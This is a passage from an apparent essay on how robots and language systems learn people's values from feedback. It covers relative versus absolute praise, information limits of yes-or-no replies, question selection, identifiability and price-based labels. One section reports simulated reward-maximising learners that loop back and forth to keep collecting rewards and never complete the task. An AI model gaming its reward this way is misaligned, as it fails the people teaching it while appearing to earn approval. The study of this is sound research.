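The views differ first on whether people can choose good replies without knowing what the learner believes. Even if they can, it is unclear how much a series of yes-or-no answers can tell the learner, what would remain undecided after any number of them, and whether grades would settle what remains. A learner might also get more from the same replies by interpreting them pragmatically, considering why a helpful teacher chose this reply over the others available. The views also differ on whether explanations change what people teach or only what they know, and on how much the learner gains when people can give reasons and instructions in words.

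## When people can answer well without understanding the learner

Information helps a person decide only if it could change the decision. A traffic report doesn't help a commuter who will take the train regardless. Likewise, knowing what the learner believes helps a teacher only if different beliefs would call for different replies. When there are few possible replies, many beliefs call for the same one, so people may be able to guide a learner they don't understand.

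The number of available replies limits how much a teacher could need to know about the learner's estimate. Suppose the teacher knows their own value weights, what the proposal would do, and how each reply would change the estimate. Each estimate the learner might have then has one best reply, so with *n* replies the possible estimates fall into at most *n* groups, one for each best reply. The teacher only has to know which group the current estimate is in, since more exact knowledge would not change the reply. Identifying the group takes at most log₂(*n*) bits, so a user with accept and reject buttons needs at most one bit about the robot's estimate, and a user with the scout game's eight replies needs at most three.

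### A button and a slider

Suppose the corridor robot now has a user whose true weight on speed is 0.8, and the robot's estimate of that weight is 0.3. The robot proposes a fast route. For simplicity, assume that accepting the route raises the estimate by 0.1 and rejecting it lowers the estimate by 0.1. The user knows this and wants the estimate as close to 0.8 as possible, so accepting is best whenever the estimate is below 0.8. A user who wrongly believes the estimate is 0.5 still accepts, and the estimate rises to 0.4, just as it would if the user knew it was 0.3.

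If a slider replaces the buttons, users can raise or lower the estimate by any amount. The user who believes the estimate is 0.5 adds 0.3, bringing it to 0.6. A user who knew the actual estimate would have added 0.5, bringing it to 0.8. The mistaken belief now leaves the estimate 0.2 too low, but the mistaken user still teaches the robot more than a perfectly informed user could with one press of a button.

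| What the user believes the estimate is (it is really 0.3) | New estimate with buttons | New estimate with the slider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

After the user sets the slider, the robot's estimate is off by exactly as much as the user misjudged its earlier estimate, whereas pressing accept leaves it off by 0.4. The slider can therefore do worse than the button only when the user's error exceeds 0.4. Even then, the slider sometimes does better, because a user who thinks the estimate is already above 0.8 will press the wrong button, as in the last row.

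The buttons fail when the real estimate and the user's guess of it lie on opposite sides of 0.8. Suppose the estimate is 0.85 and the user believes it is 0.7. The user accepts, which raises the estimate to 0.95, when rejecting would have lowered it to 0.75. (With the slider, this user would also add 0.1.) Such mistakes are unlikely while the robot's estimate is far from the truth and become more likely as it gets close.

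To see how much understanding helps overall, suppose the robot's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user's belief about it is off by 0.2, too high as often as too low. This user presses the wrong button one time in five. Telling them the exact estimate would bring the robot about 0.03 closer to the truth per reply with the buttons, and nearly 0.2 closer with the slider. Understanding helps less with the buttons mostly because even a well-informed user can move the estimate by only 0.1, so the smaller gain doesn't make the buttons a better way to teach.

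The user's mistake can also limit what the robot learns over several rounds. Suppose the user who started out believing 0.5 tracks the robot's position only by counting steps. After three acceptances, they think the robot has reached 0.8, but it is only at 0.6, where the slider would have put it in one move. The mistake didn't change their first three replies, but they now see no reason to keep pushing the robot upwards, so it stays near 0.6. In practice, users can correct their beliefs by watching what the robot proposes. Still, the example suggests that understanding should matter more in later rounds, so it is puzzling that the scouts' best-informed users had no detectable advantage by the end of the game.

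### Relative and absolute replies

The user's mistake mattered because the slider shifted the robot's estimate by a chosen amount. If the slider set the estimate directly, the user would drag it to 0.8 and the robot would have the right answer, even if the user was wrong about its previous estimate. Both sliders allow equally detailed feedback, but only the first requires the user to know the robot's current estimate.

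A reply is relative if the right choice depends on what the learner currently believes, as with "more of this". It is absolute if it states something about the teacher's values that holds whatever the learner believes, as with "speed should weigh 0.8". Coarse and rich channels can each carry both kinds:

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | "Put more weight on speed", or less | "Speed matters more to me than exploration", or less |
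| Rich | "Raise the weight on speed by 0.3" | "Speed should weigh 0.8" |

So coarse feedback doesn't always spare people from having to understand the learner, and richer feedback doesn't always require them to.

Absolute replies require people to know their own values rather than understand the learner, which is often harder than telling a slow robot to speed up. Designers can avoid both demands by asking for absolute judgements without numbers, such as which of two routes a person prefers.

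Whether accept and reject are relative or absolute depends on how the learner updates. With fixed steps of 0.1, a user who accepted every fast route because they liked fast routes would push the estimate past 0.8 to 1. To teach the robot correctly, they would have to know when to stop. The scouts' literal update largely avoids this problem because it changes the weights more when a response is more surprising, so once the weights are right, the changes cancel out on average. This works only if people accept routes about as often as the noisy-choice model predicts. If they do, a user can teach the scouts by judging routes, without knowing their current weights.

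### What people mean by good and bad

When buttons are marked "good" and "bad", someone who presses "good" might mean that the action was right (an absolute reply) or only that it was better than last time (a relative one). Researchers have studied which of these people mean, mostly with sliders or sets of five buttons that also allow stronger and weaker praise. In the main experiments, from 2006 to 2019, people taught a behaviour the experimenters had chosen, such as a path for a virtual dog, so the results are better evidence of how people use praise and punishment than of how well people convey their own value weights.

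In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog detoured around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, people moved a slider coded from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock at one end, and praise and treats at the other.

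In the first two runs, each dog behaved as described. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, so everyone saw the same first step. People scored that step 9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The average score after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

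MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this as relative feedback, and model it with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose the bad, alright and good first steps are worth 1, 5 and 9. The alright step then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that always takes the bad step, 0 for a dog that always takes the alright step, and −4 for a dog that always takes the good step.

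This model correctly predicts that the sign of the feedback depends on the dog's earlier behaviour. But it wrongly predicts feedback near zero for the alright dog, which had not changed. People punished that dog at least as much as the one that had got worse. They may have been disappointed because they expected some improvement after two rounds of training, which would fit Jeon and colleagues' idea that people judge a robot against their expectations.

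With relative feedback, people again need to understand the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues note that to give exactly the right feedback of this kind, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner. In practice, trainers estimate how it behaves from the actions they see. In the dog experiment, people didn't have to estimate this because the researchers told them how good the dog was.

Another experiment tested whether people can follow a learner's progress unaided. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), had 37 people train a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. People thought they were teaching the dog, but it was programmed to improve from random steps to a perfect walk over eight "game days" whatever feedback it received. Their daily ratings of its ability had an average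 correlation of about 0.95 with its programmed ability, though such a large improvement is easy to notice. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the previous day were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

People gave less praise as the dog got better, as the advantage model predicts, but did not stop. After two perfect days, correct steps along the path still earned roughly 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, those steps still earned about 0.4. If praise were purely relative, it would have dropped to zero once the dog always took the right step. People seem to mix the two kinds, praising an action for being correct and giving extra praise when it is new. The two sets of experiments are not fully independent, since Ho and Michael Littman worked on both.

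People also differ in which actions they reward. Ho and colleagues showed another 39 people 24 separate dogs, each taking a single step. About 15 people rewarded steps towards the house and punished other steps. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, as if "good" meant "you are allowed to be there". Most of those 16 had mentioned the goal of reaching the house when asked to describe the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it.

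Some people use rewards to guide what a learner does next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any time and attach it to an object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm applied each one to what Sophie had just done. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Sophie hadn't yet done anything with those objects that deserved praise, so people were probably telling her what to pick up next.

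Almost 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage her, or may have given up on negative rewards because she didn't visibly react to them. Some trainers also use a lack of feedback as a signal, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two learning algorithms partly around this observation.

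### When the learner misreads the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues show what can happen when a learner treats relative feedback as absolute. They trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier method that takes each piece of feedback as a sample of how good an action is. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one more reward for this, and it drove forward.

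The burst of rewards had given staying a high score. The trainer meant the single reward as "yes, keep doing that", but it was smaller than the burst, so the robot lowered its score for staying until driving forward scored higher.

MacGlashan and colleagues then designed a method called COACH, which treats any positive feedback as a reason to do the action more often. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it failed to learn one of these, going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball. But the only trainer was a co-author who knew how both methods worked, and the researchers had built the ball-and-cylinder case to expose the fault. The comparison shows that this misreading can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen with ordinary users.

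Relative praise can also mislead a learner that takes "good" to mean "correct". In the dog experiment, people praised the detour when it was an improvement. A dog that then always took the detour would never learn the shorter route.

Many learning algorithms treat feedback as a reward to collect, which causes a different problem. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house. A dog that only wants biscuits can keep earning them by walking back and forth along the path, and never go in. Ho and colleagues found at least one such loop in the feedback from 36 of the 39 people who judged single steps. People gave this kind of feedback about as often with physical options, such as shocks and biscuits, as with only words of praise and scolding.

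Ho and colleagues then tested whether people would notice the problem and change how they taught. In three studies with 180 people each, participants used five buttons to train a virtual dog, or in the last study a virtual child, for ten game days. Some learners were designed to maximise reward, while others treated feedback as evidence of which action the teacher wanted. Both kinds generally learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at teaching the second kind to finish the task. The reward maximisers often went in loops instead. The algorithms best suited to maximising reward were generally among the hardest to teach.

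People did not reduce the rewards that kept the loops going, even though they had been told their bonus depended on how well the learner performed on its own. In the first study, they gave slightly larger rewards for steps along the path when the learner planned ahead to collect them. Yet the feedback channel could carry enough information to teach the task. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only reaching the house and punished wrong moves taught every type of learner the whole task within the same ten days.

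This limits what the button-and-slider example can prove. The user could be wrong about the robot's estimate and still press the right button, but only because they knew what each button would do to that estimate. The people in these studies lacked that kind of knowledge, and it would have changed their replies. Ho and colleagues did not tell their participants how the learners used feedback, so people who knew might have taught differently.

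People can sometimes teach a system successfully even when it misreads their feedback. Sophie was also a reward collector, and 17 of the 18 people succeeded in teaching her to bake the cake. They could train her for as long as they liked, whereas Ho's participants had a fixed number of days. Thomaz and colleagues' participants also had more experience with machine learning than average. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, people's strategies greatly affected how long the teaching took, so misreading may have slowed the teaching.

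People can also notice when one of their signals has no effect. Many of Sophie's teachers tried attaching rewards to particular objects and then stopped, and several told the researchers that these rewards didn't seem to work. They were right, because the algorithm ignored which object the reward was attached to. Noticing that a signal does nothing is probably easier than working out that praise is causing the behaviour you want to stop, as Ho's participants would have had to do.

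Thomaz and Breazeal then changed Sophie to suit what people were trying to tell her, and published the results in 2008 (summarised in MacQuarrie, 2012). When people had a separate way to point to what Sophie should do next, she needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. When they could direct a reward at Sophie herself, they used positive and negative rewards more evenly, which suggests that some of the earlier praise had been encouragement. In another version, Sophie undid an action after a negative reward if she could. She learned faster, and people felt less ignored. The improvement came from giving negative rewards a visible effect, without adding any feedback options.

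## How much a yes or no can tell the learner

The scouts' users sent three yes-or-no replies a round, which carry at most 3 bits. Identifying one of the 24 possible rankings of four goals takes about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24), so one round is not enough, but two could be. Six replies over two rounds, one for each pair of goals ("does time matter more than gold?"), would settle the order.

Estimating the weights takes longer. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1 and the four sum to 1, there are 286 possible combinations. Identifying the right one takes 8.2 bits, or at least three rounds. Extra precision adds fairly few rounds, because each further bit halves the remaining possibilities. In steps of 0.01, there are 176,851 combinations, and identifying the right one takes 17.4 bits, or at least six rounds.

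The learner could do this well only if every reply were correct and split the remaining possibilities in half. Real replies are sometimes wrong, and they don't always split the possibilities evenly.

### Errors and foreseeable replies

Suppose the user presses the wrong button at random a fraction *e* of the time. Each reply then carries at most

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

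H, the entropy, measures in bits how unsure the learner is whether a given reply is correct. If the learner later received a list of the wrong replies, each reply could again give it up to one full bit. But the list itself would contain H(e) bits per reply, so a learner without it is missing that much information.

At an error rate of 20%, H is 0.72, which leaves 0.28 bits. So a user who is right four times out of five conveys little more than a quarter of what a perfect user could. At 50%, H is 1 and the replies are worthless. (A user who was wrong every time would teach as much as one who was always right, provided the learner knew.)

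| Error rate | Most a reply can carry | Rounds to rank four goals | Rounds to find weights in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 6 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 13 | 23 |

These are still minimums, and they assume that mistakes are random rather than habitual.

Users also make more mistakes on some proposals than on others. When β is 1, the user has a 27% chance of accepting a detour that is one point worse, which limits the reply to 0.16 bits. For a route four points worse, the chance falls to 2% and the limit rises to 0.87 bits. One reply about a proposal that matters a lot to the user can therefore carry more information than five replies about proposals that barely matter.

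A reply that the learner can already predict teaches it little, even if the user is perfect. If the learner assigns a 90% probability to the user accepting, the reply carries H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, on average. The user accepts nine times out of ten, which conveys only 0.15 bits each time, while the rare rejection conveys 3.3 bits. At 99%, the average drops to 0.08 bits.

### Where the scouts' information went

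Users in the three groups played between 15.4 and 16.4 rounds on average. If every round had three proposals, each user sent about 46 to 49 replies on average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a user could send about 10¹⁶ different sequences of replies in a game, assuming 18 rounds, so users had many possible messages to choose from over a whole game.

Even with 20% of replies wrong, 46 replies could carry nearly 13 bits, almost three times the amount needed to specify the ranking. The scouts could have used a very simple method, asking about each of the six pairs of goals seven times and going with the majority, which takes 14 rounds. At the same error rate, this would have put about 97% of the pairs in the right order, for a Kendall's tau of about 0.93. This assumes that the map always offered routes that set one goal against another, which it may not have.

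The actual scouts reached a tau of about 0.5 at best. A learner would average the same score if it had only the 2 bits needed to identify the first of the four goals and ordered the other three at random.

Tied goals in some missions may have lowered the scores, but they don't explain why the groups differed. Users without explanations had the same eight possible replies and almost as many rounds as the others, yet their scouts reached only about 0.2. The number of possible replies therefore can't be the whole explanation, and what each reply conveyed must have mattered a great deal. Users could have communicated the ranking with the buttons they had, whether or not knowing more about the scouts would have changed which ones they pressed.

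Some of the loss probably came from the choice of proposals. To show users what they had inferred so far, the scouts always proposed their best plan, so they expected users to accept it. Suppose the scouts usually put the chance that a route suited the user at 90%, and users pressed the wrong button 20% of the time. The scouts would then expect an acceptance 74% of the time, and each reply would carry only about 0.10 bits. At that rate, learning the ranking would take at least 15 rounds, almost the whole game.

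Those percentages are illustrative, but they would help explain why the scouts' ranking stopped improving after about the fourth round. In earlier rounds, when the weights were least accurate, users had more reason to reject routes that the scouts predicted they would like.

The three replies in a round may also have overlapped. The scouts planned as a team from a single set of weights, so if all three routes favoured speed, three acceptances conveyed little more information than one. The scouts may also have wasted some of the information they received. They kept only their current best estimate of the weights and did not record how likely the alternatives were, so they could not distinguish a weight that a dozen replies supported from one that users had barely tested.

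### Choosing the question

A learner can get more from the same buttons by choosing its questions for what the replies would teach it. To do this, it has to keep a probability for every set of weights it considers possible. When it asks question *Q* and receives reply *q*, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) × P(w)

In words, a set of weights w becomes more probable if it made the reply likely. Before asking, the learner can work out how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, and then ask the best one. This is called choosing by expected information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain as a difference between two uncertainties:

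gain = H(q | Q) − average over w of H(q | Q, w)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the reply, which is low if the reply is easy to predict. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even given the weights, because the person might hesitate or make a mistake. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give reliably.

Take the corridor robot again, and suppose it considers four weights on speed equally likely: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The rest of the weight goes to exploration, and β is 1. It can ask the user to accept or reject one of three detours:

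| What the detour does to the scores | Robot's uncertainty about the reply | User's own uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed −4, exploration +6 | 1.00 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Speed −1, exploration +9 | 0.63 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Speed −0.4, exploration +0.6 | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

The detour in the top row is the one from the earlier example. A user with either of the two lower weights on speed would probably accept it, and one with either of the two higher weights would probably reject it, so the reply helps the robot tell the two groups apart. The detour in the middle row is so favorable that the robot already assigns an 84% probability to the user accepting it, which leaves less to learn from the reply. The detour in the bottom row is almost the same as the direct route. The robot can't predict the reply, but it would learn little from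 it because the user would be close to guessing.

If the user rejects the top detour, the combined probability of the values 0.7 and 0.9 rises from 50% to 84%. Asking the same question again would gain only 0.24 bits, because the robot is now 76% sure that the user will reject the detour again.

Bıyık and colleagues developed this approach because an earlier rule, called volume removal, tended to produce questions like the one in the bottom row. Volume removal selects questions to rule out as many candidate weights as possible, without allowing for how hard they are to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out the most speeds, but nobody can see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible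 score to a question that shows the person the same movement twice. Expected information gain gives that question its lowest score.

They compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. In a later overview of his work, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık puts the improvement over the methods of the time at tenfold.

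The method depends on a model of which questions people find hard. These experiments used the noisy-choice model, in which a question is hard when the two options are close in value. This model does not account for other sources of difficulty, such as a crowded map or a tired user.

Choosing questions this way would probably have helped the scouts rank the goals, but it could also have wasted the team's time, because a scout follows any route the user accepts, even one designed as a question. The scouts' practice of proposing their best plan was meant to secure users' trust and show them the scouts' current beliefs, and those benefits would have been lost. Bıyık and colleagues did not test any of this, since their participants only chose between examples.

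A rule for when to stop asking might have suited the scouts better. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and have the robot stop when no question's gain would exceed its penalty. With this rule, the scouts might have stopped sending similar proposals after the first few rounds, or saved the user's time for a question about the minor goals.

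### How the number of questions grows

Adding goals makes the learner's task harder, though in theory not dramatically. Eight goals have 40,320 possible orders, so identifying the right one takes 15.3 bits. Three yes-or-no replies a round could provide that in six rounds if users made no errors, or in 19 if they were wrong 20% of the time. Both figures are about three times what four goals would take, and 19 rounds is a little longer than a scout game.

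Experiments with simulated users come close to these figures when the problem is simple enough. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes a language system that learns how much a user cares about qualities such as coherence and fluency. As in the scout game, the weights sum to 1. The learner picks pairs of texts so that each reply counts against weights that hold about half of the probability. It lowers the probability of those weights without setting it to zero, so a single wrong reply can't rule out the true weights.

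With four qualities, the estimates converged within 20 comparisons when replies contained no errors, and within 40 when they did. Twenty yes-or-no replies can carry at most 20 bits, which is close to the 17.4 bits needed to find four weights in steps of 0.01. Forty is fewer than the scouts' users sent. Simulated users follow the learner's assumptions much more closely than students do, but these results are further evidence that several dozen yes-or-no replies can be enough for four weights if the learner chooses its questions well. After 30 comparisons, the error was larger when there were more qualities to weigh.

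*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) reports a similar count. Its learner, which chose between routes on a grid and on street maps, converged within 15 questions for 10 simulated users. The updated version, *CRED* (2026), notes that how much a question can reveal depends on the surroundings as well as on the two routes. If there is no gold nearby, no pair of routes can show how much the user cares about gold. So the learner in both papers can change the environment in which it poses a question, whereas the scouts could only use the part of the map they were in.

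The learner's existing beliefs also affect the count. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm carrying a cup or a kitchen utensil. The robot had eight features to consider, such as the distance to a person or to a piece of fruit, but only four mattered. It had already seen ten demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one or two of those four. A robot that trusted these demonstrations spent its first questions correcting false conclusions.

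Merker and colleagues gave the robot a better starting belief. The robot kept what it had learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, assumed nothing about the neglected ones and largely ignored the irrelevant ones. It then chose questions by expected information gain, which directed them to the neglected features. After five questions, its choices were 13.0% better than those of a robot without this correction, and after ten they were 11.3% better. The corrected belief also helped when 12 people answered the questions, although in that test the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected. In this setting the robot mostly needed replies about the one or two features it was unsure of.

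More features can also make each question harder to answer. In *DAPPER* (2025), a robot learned a skill from comparisons involving two, four or six features. As the number of features increased, the options became harder to tell apart and the robot tended to need more queries. The estimate of 19 rounds for eight goals may therefore be too low, because it assumes the error rate stays at 20%.

The learner needs far more comparisons when it can't assume that value is a weighted sum. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people trying out settings on an assistive device, such as a powered leg brace. The learner had to work out both which physical outcomes each person valued and which outcomes each setting would produce for that person. To reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, it needed 958 comparisons when it chose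 settings at random, 563 when it chose them by expected information gain, and 413 with a rule that also accounted for how each trial would improve later questions. Park and Collins assume that each trial takes about two minutes, so even 413 would mean nearly 14 hours of testing for one person.

In these simulations, expected information gain helped when there were few outcomes to consider, but with the largest number it needed more comparisons than random choice did. One likely reason is that the learner chose settings by the outcomes it predicted, and when those predictions were wrong, the person answered a different and less useful question.

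Systems that learn from raw video or text can need thousands of comparisons. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) attributes this to each comparison giving at most one bit. That can only be part of the reason, since a few dozen bits would be plenty for a handful of weights. The scouts knew from the start that the mission was about time, devices, exploration and gold. A system that starts from raw data has no such list, so it also needs replies to find out which features matter.

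## What yes-or-no answers leave undecided, and whether grades settle it

Suppose one user values three routes, A, B and C, at 10, 1 and 0, and another values them at 10, 9 and 0. Both prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If neither makes mistakes, a robot that asks only about these pairs gets the same three answers from both users, however often it asks.

The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a door on route A is locked half the time, and the robot has to take route C if it finds the door locked. Setting out for A is then a 50/50 gamble between A and C, worth 5 on average. The first user would want the robot to try A, since B is worth only 1 to them, while the second would want it to take B.

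Enough comparisons between routes A, B and C can therefore establish their order, but no number of them can determine how far B lies from the other two. This limit is separate from the number of bits in a reply, because more replies of the same kind don't remove it.

A better question does help. The robot could ask whether the user prefers B for certain to the 50/50 gamble. The reply is still a single yes or no, but the two users would answer differently. By varying the odds, the robot could then find the value of B to any precision. The first user, for example, would be indifferent between B and a 10% chance of A.

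Trade-offs can do the same without asking anyone to think about probabilities. The corridor robot's detour is worth taking only if the weight on speed is below 0.6, so a user who never errs and rejects it must have a weight above that. If the same user accepts a detour that costs 2 points of speed and gains 6 of exploration, the weight must be below 6 / (2 + 6), or 0.75. The two yes-or-no replies place the weight between 0.6 and 0.75. Narrowing it further requires a detour with a different ratio of speed lost to exploration gained. If the building has none, asking about the first two again adds no information.

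### Reading strength from mistakes

Real users do make mistakes, and a learner can use them. Under the noisy-choice model, the error rate reveals the size of the gap in value:

gap = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the fraction of the time the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the first user picks B over C about 73% of the time, and the second does so about 99.99% of the time. The robot can now use plain comparisons to tell the two users apart.

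But a single answer doesn't show the user's error rate. To measure a gap of 1 to within about 0.4 either way, the robot would need roughly 130 independent answers to the same question. Larger gaps are much harder to measure because mistakes are rare. The user errs about once in 8,100 answers when the gap is 9, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. A few hundred answers without a mistake would show that the gap is large, but not how large. Large gaps are easier to measure when the user is less reliable. With β = 0.2, a gap of 9 produces a mistake about one time in seven.

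Nobody will answer the same question 130 times, and anyone who did would remember their earlier answer, so learners pool answers to different questions. Pooling works better for the corridor robot than for chatbot answers on unrelated subjects, because every reply about the robot reflects the same weight on speed.

The method also relies on people making more mistakes when two options are closer in value. Suppose both users instead press the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the question. A robot that assumes β = 1 converts each pair's 90% success rate into a gap of 2.2. The best fit to those answers puts B halfway between A and C for both users. The robot would then rate trying the locked door and taking route B as equally good, and more answers would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

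A wrong value of β does less damage. If the user's β is half what the robot assumes, the robot estimates every gap at half its true size, so the proportions between gaps stay correct. The proportions become wrong if β varies with the subject. Someone who watches the clock closely but only skims the map will make more mistakes about exploration, and the robot will underestimate how much they care about it.

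### What unlimited answers leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited feedback of various kinds would still leave undetermined about a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every step a robot could take. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. So for each kind of feedback, they looked for all the changes to the reward function that would not change the feedback.

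| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The value of steps that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole routes from the start | The value of steps the robot can't reach, and where along a route some of the value arises |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | At least the overall scale of the values; in some environments, everything except the order of single steps and which of them are worth zero |
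| Error-free comparisons of whole routes from the start | At least the scale, the value of unreachable steps, and where along a route some of the value arises |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole routes | The scale, the value of unreachable steps, and where along a route some of the value arises |

"Noisy" here means that the mistakes follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, with a β that the learner knows.

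Comparisons of whole routes can't show where along a route the value arises. If the robot is given 5 extra points for entering a stairwell and loses 5 when it leaves, every route that passes through the stairwell ends with the same total as before, so no comparison of whole routes can reveal the change. Comparing shorter stretches can, because one might end in the stairwell, before the 5 points are taken away. (If later points count for less, the amounts need a small adjustment.)

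Oddly, the table also implies that a teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Error-free comparisons show only which option the teacher values more, while the rate of mistakes adds information about how much more. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the mistakes and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of error would not have the same effect.

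Much of what the feedback leaves undecided is harmless, because the learner doesn't need to know which reward function is right if all those that fit the feedback lead to the same behaviour. The stairwell points never change which route is best, and neither does doubling every value. For a robot that will find the best plan in the environment where it was taught, most of the feedback that Skalse and colleagues study is sufficient. Error-free comparisons are not sufficient when actions have uncertain results, as with the locked door. If every route leads where the robot expects, the order of whole routes is enough to choose the best one.

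Moving the robot to a new environment causes further problems. Comparisons made in the old building can't reveal the value of steps that were impossible there but may be possible in the new one. Demonstrations leave more undecided. Suppose a ramp usually leads to the exit but sometimes sends the robot back to the entrance. If someone takes the ramp, a learner can infer something about its average value, but not how good or bad each outcome is. That average no longer applies in a building where the ramp has different odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned values of actions whose odds have changed could be anything.

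These results allow every step to have its own value. The scouts' design relies on a much stronger assumption, that four weights (on time, devices, exploration and gold) explain everything the user cares about. A learner with only these weights can apply them to a new map, but it cannot represent points for a stairwell. This restriction removes much of the ambiguity if the assumption is right, but if the user does care about stairwells, the scouts can never learn it.

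### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models even though they would give identical comparisons. Any algorithm that uses only comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

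The theorem rules out an algorithm that always succeeds, but not one that usually does. How often this limit matters depends on how often training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on ordinary comparisons and tracked its performance on 100 held-out examples. By the measure the training was meant to improve, the model got better on average but ended up worse than it started on 27% of the examples. Training made these trade-offs without any information about which ones were worthwhile.

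Grades from 1 to 5 would separate the two users in the opening example if both used the scale evenly, because one would put B near the bottom and the other near the top. But people don't have to use it evenly. Someone might give the best route a 5, the middle one a 3 and the worst a 1, however much better one is than the next. Whitfill and Slocum reject such scales because a 5 doesn't mean "five times as good as a 1". They use money instead. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first is worth five times as much to them as the second.

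Whitfill and Slocum had labellers compare two answers to a prompt, choose the better one, and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They prove that a learner with such prices for every pair of answers would always choose the model the developer prefers. The proof assumes that the prices are accurate and that each dollar is worth the same to the person, however many they have already spent.

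Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. They reported informally that naming a price made each item take only 6–10% longer, though nobody seems to have timed this carefully. In a small separate check, the labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar, and they rescaled each labeller's prices to have the same spread. Rescaling corrects for a labeller who overstates everything by the same factor. It wouldn't correct for one who overstates what they would pay for safer medical advice but not for better style, and the prices are supposed to settle trade-offs of that sort.

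They then trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, and used both to predict prices left out of training. The model trained on prices had 55.92% lower squared error. Some advantage was to be expected, since only that model was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. Still, the result suggests that the usual way of inferring strength of preference from choices misses much of what people say when asked directly.

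Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether prices lead to better models:

| Test | Choices only | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model the labeller prefers overall (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases, ties count for both) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
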